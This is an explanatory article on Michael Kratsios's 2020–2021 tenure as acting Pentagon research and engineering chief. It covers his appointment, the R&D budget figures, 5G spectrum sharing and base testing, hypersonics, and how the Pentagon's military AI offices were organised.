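# Michael Kratsios as Acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, 2020–2021

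## What was the job, and how did the White House technology chief come to hold it?

Michael Kratsios was Chief Technology Officer of the United States from August 2019 until the first Trump administration ended on 20 January 2021. From 10 July 2020 until the same date, he was also acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. An acting official temporarily performs the duties of a post that normally requires presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. The Senate had confirmed Kratsios for the White House job but never voted on him for the Pentagon job.

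### The two offices

The US CTO works in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science and technology and coordinates federal research policy. Kratsios's White House biography, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described the job as "aligning the development of new technologies with the Administration's priorities." He led work on national strategies for fields such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing, helped draft the administration's research budget priorities, and headed US delegations to the G7, the G20 and the OECD.

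The US CTO has little money to direct. Each federal agency draws up its own research budget instead of sharing a central fund. The White House budget office reviews these budgets and Congress decides them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2020). A US CTO who wants the government to spend more on a technology therefore has to persuade the people who control the budgets. The Pentagon's is the largest, with 41.4% of federal research and development money in fiscal year 2020.

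The R&E under secretary works on the Pentagon's side of that relationship. Under the U.S. Code's *Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering* (2018), the holder sets policy for all defense research, engineering, prototyping, experimentation and developmental testing (tests engineers run while a system is still in design), and supervises that work, including the allocation of resources. The holder is also the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on technology development. The under secretary ranks above the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force on these matters, but below them on all others. The Department of Defense's charter for the post adds manufacturing and the protection of technology to the under secretary's advisory duties.

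In July 2020 the under secretary also oversaw several organizations directly. Shepardson (2020), reporting for Reuters on the day of the announcement, listed them:

- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research
- the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys and tests commercial technology
- the Missile Defense Agency, which develops defenses against ballistic missiles
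- the Space Development Agency, which the Pentagon created in March 2019 to put satellites into orbit quickly
- the department's laboratories.

The under secretary was also responsible for the Pentagon's "modernization priorities", including 5G, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and microelectronics, although the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center reported to a different official.

### Why Congress created the post

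Until 2018, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics was responsible for both developing new military technology and buying weapons. Congress divided the job in a law of 23 December 2016, and the new post of under secretary for research and engineering came into being on 1 February 2018. Thomas (2017) noted in *Former NASA Administrator Mike Griffin Picked for New Defense Research and Engineering Post* that the Pentagon had last had an under secretary with that title in 1986.

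Congress wanted to separate research from acquisition to encourage more risk-taking. It argued that an acquisition bureaucracy exists to control cost and prevent mistakes, and that its heavy managerial controls suit production contracts better than experiments. Pentagon leaders opposed the change, arguing that it would cut the links by which a successful prototype becomes something the armed forces buy. Congress accepted that there would be friction, which it called a "healthy tension", but answered that good leadership and management could contain it. Much therefore depended on who held the job. The statute requires the president to appoint someone with an extensive background in technology, science or engineering, and with experience managing complex or advanced technological programs.

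### The budget figures

Accounts of the appointment give different figures for the budget. In a 2025 questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, as the nominee to direct OSTP, Kratsios wrote that he had overseen a "$60 billion R&D budget" at the Pentagon. The Washington Times (2020) put the figure at more than $106 billion. Both figures fit the president's budget request for fiscal year 2021, which began on 1 October 2020, but they measure different things.

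The larger number is for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E), the part of the defense budget that pays for new technology before the department buys it in quantity. The Pentagon sorts this money by type of work into categories 6.1 to 6.8, which the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2020) describes. The early categories cover research, and 6.4 and 6.5 cover prototypes and the development of particular systems. Category 6.6 pays for management support, including test ranges and laboratory upkeep, and 6.7 pays for upgrades to systems already in the field or approved for full production.

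The smaller number leaves out the last of these categories. In 2016 the White House budget office narrowed its definition of "development" to match international statistical rules, which do not count upgrading an existing aircraft as research and development. As a result, the Pentagon stopped reporting categories 6.7 and 6.6 as R&D. *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified* (2021), from the National Science Foundation's statistics center, gives $38.7 billion for category 6.7 and $6.8 billion for category 6.6 in the proposed 2020 budget.

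| Count | What it covers | FY2020, enacted | FY2021, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Basic research, applied research and advanced technology development (6.1 to 6.3) | about $16 billion | about $14 billion |
| R&D, narrow definition | Research and experimental development, without management support, upgrades to fielded systems or software pilots | $64.5 billion | $59.8 billion |
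| RDT&E | All categories, in the main research title of the defense budget | $105.4 billion | $106.6 billion |

Kratsios did not say which count he was using, but his $60 billion almost certainly came from the narrow definition, which gives $59.8 billion.

Supervising this money does not give the under secretary the power to spend it. About 77% of the RDT&E request for 2021 was for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, which run their own programs. Another $24.4 billion was for the defense-wide account, which funds DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency and others. When the White House chose the first under secretary in 2017, the Pentagon had not yet said what share of RDT&E the new official would have authority over.

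The timing narrowed Kratsios's influence further. President Trump sent the 2021 request to Congress on 10 February 2020, five months before Kratsios arrived at the Pentagon, and the House passed its version on 31 July, three weeks after he started. The request would have raised total RDT&E by 1.1% and cut science and technology by 12.4%. Congress provided $111 billion, an increase of 2%, and raised the early-stage research accounts by 5%, according to *Final FY21 Appropriations* (Thomas, 2021).

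### Griffin's departure

The post became vacant when Mike Griffin, its first holder, resigned together with his deputy, Lisa Porter. In an email to staff on 23 June 2020, quoted in Defense One's *The Pentagon's Research Chief and His Deputy Are Resigning* (2020), they said they were leaving to pursue a "private-sector opportunity" together. Their last day was 10 July, and they soon registered a company, Logiq, Inc. Two other senior Pentagon officials, the acting comptroller and an acting assistant secretary, had resigned the week before. But Thomas (2020), in *Kratsios Steps In After Griffin Resigns as Pentagon R&D Head*, knew of no report that a particular incident had driven Griffin out or that his exit was part of the wider turnover.

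Under Griffin, an aerospace engineer who had run NASA from 2005 to 2009, RDT&E funding grew from $74 billion to $105 billion, which paid for more work on hypersonics, space technology and secure microelectronics. He also quarreled with other officials and with Congress. The first director of the Space Development Agency left within five months over how to run it. When Griffin tried to move the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for existing weapons, into DARPA, its director resigned and Congress moved the office from his control to the deputy secretary of defense's. His decision to cancel a new missile interceptor, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, angered members of Congress, including a senator from Alaska, where the interceptors' silos would stand empty. The day before news of the resignations broke, the House Armed Services Committee recommended removing the Missile Defense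 Agency from his control (Air Force Times, 2020). Kratsios inherited that dispute and another over how soon the Space Development Agency should move to the new Space Force.

### The choice of Kratsios

Defense Secretary Mark Esper announced the replacement on Monday 13 July and backdated it to 10 July, so the post was never officially vacant. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Names Acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering* (2020), Esper said he wanted someone who had experience in "identifying and developing new technologies" and had worked closely with a wide range of companies. The Washington Times reported that Esper had sought out Kratsios for his Silicon Valley experience and wanted him to concentrate on artificial intelligence, 5G and other emerging technologies. Esper's statement did not mention experience running large weapons programs, which Griffin had and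 Kratsios did not.

Kratsios was 33. He graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in politics, worked briefly as an analyst at Barclays, and in 2010 joined Clarium Capital, a hedge fund founded by the investor Peter Thiel. According to his Senate questionnaire, he was chief compliance officer there for several years and then chief financial officer for a year. From 2014 to 2017 he was a principal and chief of staff at Thiel Capital. He entered the White House in 2017 as deputy US CTO. Because President Trump left the post of OSTP director vacant, Kratsios was the office's most senior official for about two years, until Kelvin Droegemeier arrived as director. The Senate unanimously confirmed Kratsios as US CTO in August 2019. By the summer of 2020 the Pentagon could credit him with designing the American AI Initiative, setting up the National Quantum Coordination Office, and launching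 a consortium that gave COVID-19 researchers time on supercomputers. Thomas noted that he had no previous experience in the defense sector and called him "an unusual choice".

Mark Lewis became the deputy, also in an acting capacity. He had been chief scientist of the Air Force from 2004 to 2008 and had then directed the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which carries out studies for OSTP and other agencies. Griffin had brought him to the Pentagon in November 2019 as director of defense research and engineering for modernization, and Lewis kept that job while serving as acting deputy. From July 2020, the two most senior people in the Pentagon's research office were therefore both temporary, and both had a second full job. Kratsios's other job was at the White House, and Thomas described his Pentagon service as part-time.

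### The legal basis and the end of the tenure

In its announcement the department wrote only that Kratsios "had been designated", without naming who had designated him or under what law. The obvious candidate is the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2025), that law is generally the only means by which a government employee can temporarily fill a Senate-confirmed post in an executive agency, with certain exceptions. There are three routes in the U.S. Code's *Acting officer* section:

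- The "first assistant" to the vacant office takes over automatically.
- The president may instead direct someone who already holds a Senate-confirmed post to take over.
- The president may also direct a senior employee of the same agency to do so, if that person worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

Only the second route fits, since Kratsios held a Senate-confirmed post as US CTO. He was not Griffin's deputy. Porter held that job and left on the same day as Griffin. Kratsios had also never worked at the Pentagon, which excludes the route for senior employees. This is a strong inference, but the department cited no provision.

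Sources differ slightly on who made the appointment. Nextgov's *WH CTO to take over DOD's top research role* (2020) reported that Esper named Kratsios. The Washington Times attributed the designation to President Trump, as did Kratsios in the 2025 questionnaire. Under the vacancies law, only the president can make such a designation, so most likely Esper asked for Kratsios and Trump designated him.

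An acting official who comes in this way needs no new Senate vote, and the vacancies law requires no particular expertise. The technical background that Congress required in 2016 is a condition for appointment to the permanent post. The vacancies law does, however, generally bar a person from acting in a post once the president has nominated them to fill it, unless they were its first assistant for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. If Trump had nominated Kratsios as under secretary, Kratsios would probably have had to give up the acting role while the Senate considered him.

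Under the U.S. Code's *Time limitation* section, an acting official may ordinarily serve for no more than 210 days, beginning on the day the vacancy occurs. Counted from 10 July 2020, the last permitted day was 4 February 2021. (The Washington Times dated Griffin's departure to 1 July rather than 10 July, which would have made the last day 26 January.) Kratsios left both posts before either deadline, on 20 January 2021, when President Biden took office. That was the 195th day counting from 10 July. Terry Emmert followed him at the Pentagon, also in an acting capacity, and the department had no Senate-confirmed research chief until Heidi Shyu took up the post in July 2021, a little over a year after Griffin left.

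## What did Kratsios do about 5G and hypersonics?

Kratsios first set out his plans for the Pentagon job on 13 August 2020, in a pre-recorded talk with Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. CSET listed three priorities from the talk:

- using the Pentagon's "unique authorities" to test and evaluate new technology
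- rethinking federal research and the government's dealings with private companies
- sharing more research with allies, and making sure that allied equipment works together.

His main example of the first priority was 5G, the fifth generation of wireless networks. *A Plan to Turn Military Bases Into 'Sandboxes' for 5G* (Knight, 2020) described a scheme to let companies test the technology on military land. Kratsios later explained that bases appeal to companies because they already have the space, staff and regulatory clearance, while elsewhere a company has to negotiate with state and local officials, obtain permits for poles and pay for antennas. The Pentagon had already chosen the first four bases in October 2019, before he took the post.

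Inside Defense, in an article that CSET reposted, called Kratsios "a notable foil" to Griffin, who had usually talked about missile defense and hypersonic missiles. Kratsios barely mentioned either and concentrated on commercial technologies such as artificial intelligence and 5G. He changed the policy less than the tone, keeping all 11 of Griffin's modernization priorities. Hypersonics had already slipped to third, behind microelectronics and 5G, before Griffin left. MeriTalk reported that Kratsios also pointed to DARPA's budget, the largest in the agency's history, which he had inherited too.

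When he did mention hypersonics, he used them to argue that teams developing different technologies should not work in isolation, because a hypersonic missile depends on many other technologies. Defense News, in another article reposted by CSET, reported that he wanted his office to settle disagreements between research organizations and stop several laboratories from doing the same work. Staff were already drawing up a road map for each technology.

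### Commercial or military technology first?

Three months later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offered a more systematic case for putting commercial technology first. In CNAS's *Defense Technology Strategy* (2020), Paul Scharre and Ainikki Riikonen divided the Pentagon's technology investments into three tiers:

- **Digital technologies**, such as AI, networks and sensors. Companies develop many of these anyway, and the Pentagon's first priority should be to adapt them quickly for military use.
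- **Military-only technologies**, such as hypersonic missiles and high-energy lasers. The Pentagon should pay for these where they have clear operational value, but expect gradual progress.
- **"Wild cards"**, such as quantum computing. These are unlikely to be ready soon but would have very large effects, so they deserve smaller investments as a hedge.

The argument starts from the fall in US defense research from 36% of global R&D spending in 1960 to 3.7% in 2016. The Pentagon can therefore no longer set the direction of most technology, and gains more by adopting other people's inventions faster than its rivals do. Digital technology is also improving far faster than other technologies. The computing power used in the largest AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while a 10 to 30% improvement can be significant in fields such as materials or energy.

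This supports Kratsios's emphasis but is not a case against spending on hypersonics. Scharre and Riikonen pointed out that the Pentagon has to fund military-only technologies because companies will not. The rate of improvement is also an imperfect guide to military value. A missile only slightly better than its predecessor may matter a great deal if existing defenses can no longer stop it.

CNAS was more critical of how the Pentagon chose its priorities. Griffin had changed his published list about four times in little more than two years, and senior officials had variously named AI, hypersonics, nuclear modernization and microelectronics as the top priority. Scharre and Riikonen included Kratsios's August speech, which had its own list of technologies, in their account of these changes. They wanted the Pentagon to set priorities by a published method that would survive a change of leadership.

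### The mid-band spectrum release

On 10 August 2020, three days before the speech, the White House and the Pentagon announced that the military would share 100 megahertz of radio spectrum, from 3450 to 3550 megahertz, with commercial 5G networks. 5G carriers want this mid-band spectrum because it travels farther than higher frequencies and carries more data than lower ones. The US military held much of the country's usable mid-band spectrum, while China was already building 5G networks on such frequencies.

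Military radars on land, ships and aircraft used this band for air defense, missile and gunfire control, air traffic control and tracking incoming mortar fire. Its release gave carriers a continuous 530 megahertz when combined with the spectrum just above it.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial spectrum, set the sharing rules in March 2021 in *Facilitating Shared Use in the 3100–3550 MHz Band*. The rules move most military systems to other frequencies and generally let carriers transmit at full power throughout the contiguous United States. The remaining military systems must not cause carriers harmful interference.

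The exceptions are places such as training ranges, test sites and Navy home ports. In the 33 "Cooperative Planning Areas", the military keeps using the band, so a carrier may have to reduce its power, add filters or change the angle of its antennas, and it cannot claim protection from military interference. In "Periodic Use Areas", most of which overlap with the Cooperative Planning Areas, carriers have to coordinate with the military during particular periods. None of these places is closed to commercial networks, and a carrier can negotiate wider use with the military operator.

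In December 2020 Congress required the FCC to start an auction of the 3.45 GHz band by the end of 2021. Bidding opened in October 2021 and finished on 4 January 2022. According to the FCC's *Auction of Flexible-Use Service Licenses* (2022), 23 bidders won 4,041 licenses for a total of $22.5 billion before discounts. This was well above the legal minimum of about $14.8 billion, which was 110% of the expected cost of moving military systems and sharing the band, according to TelecomLead's *FCC reveals winners of 5G spectrum auction in 3.45 GHz band*.

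Kratsios called the release the fastest transfer of spectrum from federal to commercial use in history, according to Next TV's *DOD Agrees to Share Midband Spectrum for Commercial 5G*. An official told reporters that such transfers can often take six or seven years. The auction ended less than 21 months after the first White House meeting in April 2020. But the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages federal use of spectrum, had picked out the band for study in early 2018. Measured from then, the transfer took nearly four years, still less than the six or seven the official cited.

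Kratsios presented the release to the press, but Associated Press' *Pentagon offers military airwaves for 5G wireless networks* (2020) identified him only as US CTO. In a Department of Defense statement, Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, traced the decision to a mid-April meeting, after which a joint team worked for 15 weeks. Kratsios joined the Pentagon about 12 weeks into that work. Deasy wrote that Esper led the effort with the leadership of OSTP and the National Economic Council, and that 180 military specialists took part.

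Lopez (2020), in *AMBIT Gambit Pays Off, Advances U.S. 5G Efforts*, named Esper and the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, as the chairs of the steering group. Kratsios was not among the three other senior officials Lopez listed as supporting them. OSTP lent outside experts to the Pentagon's team. Most likely, Kratsios contributed from the White House, and his new post had little to do with the outcome.

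The deal did not settle how the Pentagon should negotiate over spectrum. In June 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that companies and other outside parties might decline to join future studies by the Pentagon and NTIA unless the two agencies clarified how they would collaborate.

### Ligado and GPS

A separate spectrum dispute was under way when Kratsios arrived. In April 2020 the FCC had allowed Ligado Networks to build a ground-based wireless network on frequencies close to those of GPS. The Pentagon objected because GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and stronger transmissions nearby could drown them out. Griffin had argued against the decision before a Senate committee in May.

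The Pentagon was in a very different position in each dispute. It used the mid-band frequencies itself, so it could identify where it needed protection and negotiate terms. Ligado held its own licenses, and the Pentagon could only object to the effects on its own receivers. White House officials would not tell reporters whether the mid-band release was related to the administration's opposition to opening up spectrum elsewhere.

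The Pentagon had taken its position before Kratsios arrived, and neither of his posts gave him power over the FCC's decision. Congress later restricted Pentagon contracts with companies using the disputed frequencies. Ligado never launched the network and filed for bankruptcy in January 2025.

### The 5G test bases

In October 2020 Kratsios announced $600 million in awards to 15 main contractors for 5G tests at five bases. Department of Defense's *DOD Announces $600 Million for 5G Experimentation and Testing at Five Installations* lists the projects:

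| Base | Chosen | What it was to test | Main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill Air Force Base, Utah | October 2019 | Ways for airborne radars and 5G networks to share the same frequencies | Nokia, Ericsson, General Dynamics, Booz Allen Hamilton, Key Bridge Wireless, Shared Spectrum Company |
| Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | October 2019 | Training and mission planning with augmented and virtual reality | GBL System Corp., AT&T, Oceus Networks, Booz Allen Hamilton |
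| Naval Base San Diego, California | October 2019 | A "smart warehouse" that tracks supplies moving between shore and ships | AT&T, GE Research, Vectrus, Deloitte |
| Marine Corps Logistics Base Albany, Georgia | October 2019 | A smart warehouse for storing and maintaining vehicles | Federated Wireless, GE Research, KPMG, Scientific Research Corporation |
| Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada | May 2020 | Mobile command posts that are harder to destroy than a single fixed center | AT&T |

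The Hill project was relevant to the argument over mid-band spectrum because it covered 3100 to 3450 megahertz, directly below the frequencies released in August. If radars and 5G could share this band too, the military might be able to open more spectrum without giving up its radars.

Almost all of the Pentagon's 5G testing program predated Kratsios. The Department of Defense's *DOD Names First Bases to Host Initial 5G Testing and Experimentation* shows that the Pentagon had settled on spectrum sharing, virtual-reality training and smart warehouses in 2019. The department asked companies for proposals in early 2020 and named seven more bases for a second round in June. According to its *DOD Kicks Off World's Largest Dual-Use 5G Testing Effort*, it planned about three years of work at the first five bases, with full-scale experiments by the second year. Kratsios ran the office when it awarded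 the contracts, and he promoted the program energetically.

By January 2021, the month he left, there were more than three dozen main contracts involving over 100 companies, according to Joint Base San Antonio's *DOD's inaugural foray into 5G experimentation on track* (2021). The five test networks were still under construction, and officials expected them all to be running by the autumn. The office was still collecting proposals for the second round.

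Albany has the best-documented success. Federated Wireless (2025) valued its contract there at $16.2 million. The base had turned to 5G because fiber-optic cable was expensive to install and Wi-Fi worked poorly in its buildings. The test site Navy officials visited in April 2023 was a 200,000-square-foot warehouse (Ghiringhelli, 2023, *NIWC Atlantic Leaders Tour 5G Smart Warehouse at MCLB Albany*). In August 2024 the Pentagon's chief information officer declared the demonstration a success and said it had been transferred to the Department of the Navy. The Marine Corps then authorized the network to connect to its wider computer systems (Napier, 2026, *Marine Corps Grants Authority to Operate*), more than five years after the original award.

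The other bases are harder to judge, partly because of the 5G implementation plan that Kratsios's own office wrote. In December 2019, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to write a 5G strategy and a plan for carrying it out. The strategy came out in May 2020, before Kratsios arrived, and the implementation plan followed on 15 December (Department of Defense, 2020). The plan covered 17 areas of work, including the test bases, cybersecurity, technical standards and cooperation with allies.

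Auditors later found that they could not use the plan to measure progress. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Progress in Implementing Secure Fifth-Generation Wireless Communications Technologies* (2025) credited the department with starting work in all 17 areas, but found that the plan had no timelines or milestones for any of them. For 13 areas, the plan also failed to assign responsibilities or explain how anyone would monitor and evaluate the work. The section on the test bases did cover responsibilities, monitoring and evaluation, but officials could not give the auditors a summary of lessons from the demonstrations they had ended.

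The original omissions occurred during Kratsios's tenure, but his successors share the blame for what followed, because nobody updated the plan after 2020, even when responsibility for 5G passed to the chief information officer in October 2023. The Pentagon now aims to have 5G at all its installations by the end of 2028. It expects most to use commercial networks, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Unveils Private 5G Strategy to Boost Military Networks*, so Albany's private network may remain the exception.

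### Hypersonic research

A hypersonic weapon flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way to its target. Long-range ballistic missiles fly just as fast, but they follow a predictable arc for most of their flight, which helps defenders work out where to intercept them. One main type of hypersonic weapon, the glide vehicle, rides up on a rocket and then glides to its target. The other, the hypersonic cruise missile, uses a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound.

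Both are difficult to build. The air around the weapon becomes hot enough to damage its skin and electronics, and a scramjet has only a few thousandths of a second to mix and burn its fuel. Few wind tunnels can reproduce the speed, heat and duration of a real flight, so engineers depend on computer models, which they have to check against expensive flight tests.

In October 2020 the Pentagon chose Texas A&M's engineering research agency to run a University Consortium for Applied Hypersonics, with $20 million a year for five years. The consortium was to fund university research on hypersonics and train engineers in the field. It reported to the Joint Hypersonics Transition Office, which the Pentagon had set up in April 2020 to move research into weapons programs. Congress had already called for a university consortium when it funded the office for fiscal year 2020. The five-year term ended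 in the autumn of 2025.

The United States and Australia announced SCIFiRE, the Southern Cross Integrated Flight Research Experiment, on 30 November 2020 as a joint project to build and fly full-size prototypes of a hypersonic cruise missile. Kratsios publicly backed the agreement, which matched his promise in August of more research with allies. The two countries had been carrying out hypersonic flight experiments together for more than a decade to gather data, and SCIFiRE changed the aim to developing a prototype weapon.

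SCIFiRE went further than the other hypersonics work of those six months. In September 2022 the US Air Force gave Raytheon, working with Northrop Grumman, a contract of about $985 million to develop the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, which drew on SCIFiRE's designs. By 2025 the missile program was behind schedule.

### US-made drones

Kratsios later cited a program to supply the government with US-made drones as one of his achievements at the Pentagon. The program, known as Blue sUAS (for "small unmanned aircraft systems"), gave federal agencies an alternative to Chinese drones, which officials considered a security risk. The Defense Innovation Unit, which was under his authority, announced the first five approved models in August 2020, about six weeks after he started. The program grew out of an Army project for a small reconnaissance drone, and the unit had been working with manufacturers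 since 2019, so nearly all the work behind the announcement predated Kratsios. The list of approved drones remained in use after he left and grew well beyond the original five.

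## How much authority did Kratsios have over military AI?

Esper had wanted Kratsios to concentrate on artificial intelligence, but in 2020 several officials shared the Pentagon's AI work. Kratsios oversaw much of the research, through DARPA, the defense laboratories and the DIU. Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, oversaw the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was responsible for bringing AI into military use. The Army, Navy and Air Force also ran their own AI projects.

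### Who controlled what in 2020

The Pentagon established the JAIC in June 2018 and placed it under the chief information officer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center was to coordinate the department's AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. On its face, this rule covered large projects at DARPA and the DIU, so the JAIC had a formal role in some of the work under Kratsios, although the center itself answered to Deasy.

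The JAIC's first projects were mostly in maintenance, disaster relief, health and administration. *Delivering AI to Warfighters Is Strategic Imperative* (Vergun, 2020) reports several results that Deasy described in September 2020. The JAIC had built a model that helped Army special operations crews predict when Black Hawk helicopter engines would need maintenance, and software that checked thousands of administrative documents for consistency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it built a tool within weeks that helped the National Guard manage supplies and limit panic buying. It was also starting work on tools to help front-line commanders make decisions.

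The center was growing fast but still small. Its budget rose from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $268 million in 2020, equal to about a quarter of 1% of the Pentagon's RDT&E money that year. The department planned to spend about $1.6 billion on it over the next few years.

The JAIC could not make the armed forces adopt AI. A Council on Foreign Relations article, *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence*, later described this as one of the JAIC's main weaknesses. The article also cited a count by the data company Govini of 15 separate defense organizations working on AI and related technologies in fiscal year 2021, often without formal coordination.

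The center also could not award its own contracts. It usually went through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, or the DIU, C4ISRNET reported. Kratsios's side of the Pentagon therefore handled some of the JAIC's purchasing, but this gave him no formal say in its priorities.

Separating research from deployment makes more sense for a missile than for software, much of which the Pentagon can buy from companies and adapt. Esper acknowledged this in *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, saying that the private sector led in software and that the military needed to be "fast followers". The DIU did some of the work of buying and adapting commercial software under Kratsios. But Deasy oversaw the office mainly responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces, even though Kratsios had been advocating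 the rapid use of commercial technology since August.

### AI research under Kratsios

DARPA did the most prominent AI research in Kratsios's organizations. In the last of three rounds of trials, in the summer of 2020, an AI system defeated an experienced Air Force pilot in a simulated F-16 dogfight. Esper announced that a contest with full-size aircraft would follow in 2024. He also cited DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which used machine learning to help radios share frequencies without a person assigning them.

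Kratsios inherited both efforts, and there is no sign that he started, canceled or redirected a major AI program. The budget timetable also gave him little chance to start one.

### The conversation with the JAIC's acting director

In September 2020 Kratsios spoke with Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's acting director, at the Pentagon's first AI symposium. The Simons Center's *CTO speaks of "whole-of-government commitment" to AI* dates the talk to 10 September. The JAIC's blog post *Making AI Real* (2020) dates it to 9 September, the opening day, and is more likely to be right because the JAIC organized the event.

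The JAIC listed Kratsios only by his Pentagon title, while the Simons Center gave both titles. What he talked about was mostly White House policy. According to the Potomac Officers Club's *DoD's Michael Kratsios Discusses Importance of Allies, Partnerships to National AI Strategy*, he went through the four parts of the national AI strategy that President Trump had set out in an executive order:

- **Research.** The government should put more effort into AI research and coordinate it better.
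- **Workforce.** Grants and fellowships should provide a steady supply of AI scientists.
- **Regulation.** The government should remove barriers to commercial use. Kratsios was concerned about technologies "born in captivity", such as drones and autonomous vehicles, apparently meaning those that had faced heavy regulation from the start.
- **Allies.** The United States and its partners should offer alternatives to the AI applications that their adversaries were using.

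Kratsios told Mulchandani that American breakthroughs in AI required "a whole-of-government commitment to the endeavor". The Simons Center noted that he also discussed research funding and the ethical use of AI, but gave no details of either.

The JAIC was already doing much of the Pentagon's practical work on AI ethics and cooperation with allies. The department had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the center was running a nine-week course on them for staff who built or delivered AI systems. It was due to launch a partnership with defense organizations from more than ten countries the following week. Kratsios could speak for the government's AI policy, but Mulchandani's center ran these programs and reported to Deasy.

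### How Congress moved the JAIC

Congress was by then considering whether the JAIC should report to someone more senior. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress had created two years earlier, had recommended that the JAIC's director report to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. The commission wanted the JAIC to have primary responsibility for AI and the chief information officer to concentrate on modernizing the department's other digital systems.

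In June 2020 a House subcommittee adopted part of this advice. Its proposal gave the deputy secretary authority over the JAIC but allowed the deputy to return it to the chief information officer, according to C4ISRNET. The subcommittee said it wanted to improve the center's visibility and its access to data, which AI developers need to train their systems. It also proposed a board of directors with six senior defense officials and up to five outside experts.

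The final version, in the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2021, required the JAIC to report directly to the deputy secretary. It also addressed the contracting problem by authorizing the director to buy up to $75 million of AI technology and services. The board became advisory, with members from industry and universities.

Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who first led the JAIC, had asked for the purchasing authority in May 2020 because the lack of it was slowing the center down. Lindsey Sheppard of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told C4ISRNET that finding a suitable contract could take years. She also thought the higher reporting line would help AI stay a priority under the incoming Biden administration.

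Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021, 19 days before Kratsios left. The published accounts of his talk with Mulchandani do not include any view on whom the JAIC should report to. Congress had it report to the deputy secretary, so the reform did not increase the R&E under secretary's authority over the center.

The commission did want to strengthen Kratsios's post in other ways. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published in October, proposed making the R&E under secretary co-chair of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which reviews what new capabilities the armed forces need. It also proposed a dedicated fund for promising AI technologies, because defense budgets are planned so far ahead that a successful research project can run out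 of money before anyone tests it in realistic conditions.

The commission also proposed that a joint council of the R&E office, the JAIC and the armed forces oversee a new program of AI research by companies that did not usually work for the Pentagon. It therefore wanted to strengthen the R&E office and the JAIC and have them work together, without putting either in charge of the other.

### From the JAIC to the CDAO

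On 8 December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which succeeded the JAIC and reported directly to her. The Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon's AI office moved from the chief information officer to the deputy secretary at this point, although the 2021 law had already required the change.

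The CDAO combined the JAIC with the Pentagon's data office, a team of software specialists called the Defense Digital Service, and Advana, a data analysis program. The 2022 Council on Foreign Relations article supported the merger because AI depends on good data and the Pentagon's was scattered and inconsistent. It argued that the JAIC had tried to advise on policy, pay for research and build software, and was not well equipped to lead on either policy or algorithms. The armed forces were also investing more in AI, so an independent center was less necessary. But the article warned that without one, AI might receive less attention if future Pentagon leaders cared less about it.

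### The 2025 transfer to the R&E under secretary

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the new R&E under secretary, with immediate effect. Michael's post now covered both the office that put AI into use and most of the central research organizations, a combination Kratsios never had.

Feinberg wanted one official to be responsible for AI strategy, development and use, so that research would reach the armed forces faster. He also wanted to settle who would manage and pay for the department's main AI and data systems over the long term. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025) quotes a defense official promising that the move would not add "review layers or bureaucratic processes".

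Shanahan objected that, whatever the intention, moving the office out from under the deputy secretary signaled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. He thought the reorganization would have made more sense if AI were already in wider use. He also noted that Feinberg had not explained what would happen to the CDAO's links with the combatant commands, which direct military operations around the world and had been testing its technology.

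Radha Plumb, a former head of the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Pentagon official, made a related argument in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025). They wrote that the Pentagon already had useful AI tools and needed to spread them, and that moving the CDAO into a research organization suggested the tools were still experimental. They also expected slower administrative and budget procedures to delay the CDAO's work.

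Their main example was CJADC2, a program to connect military command systems. CDAO staff had worked directly with senior leaders and the system's future users, producing a basic working version in 18 months and deploying it globally six months later. This is good evidence that the old arrangement could work, though it does not show that the new one would fail. Shanahan and Plumb had also each run CDAO or its predecessor, so they knew its work well but had a reason to value its standing.

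Another former official told Breaking Defense that the transfer could be welcome if it meant AI was becoming a normal part of the department's work. Horowitz thought the result would depend on how far the armed forces had already adopted AI, since a powerful central office matters less once they can carry on without one.

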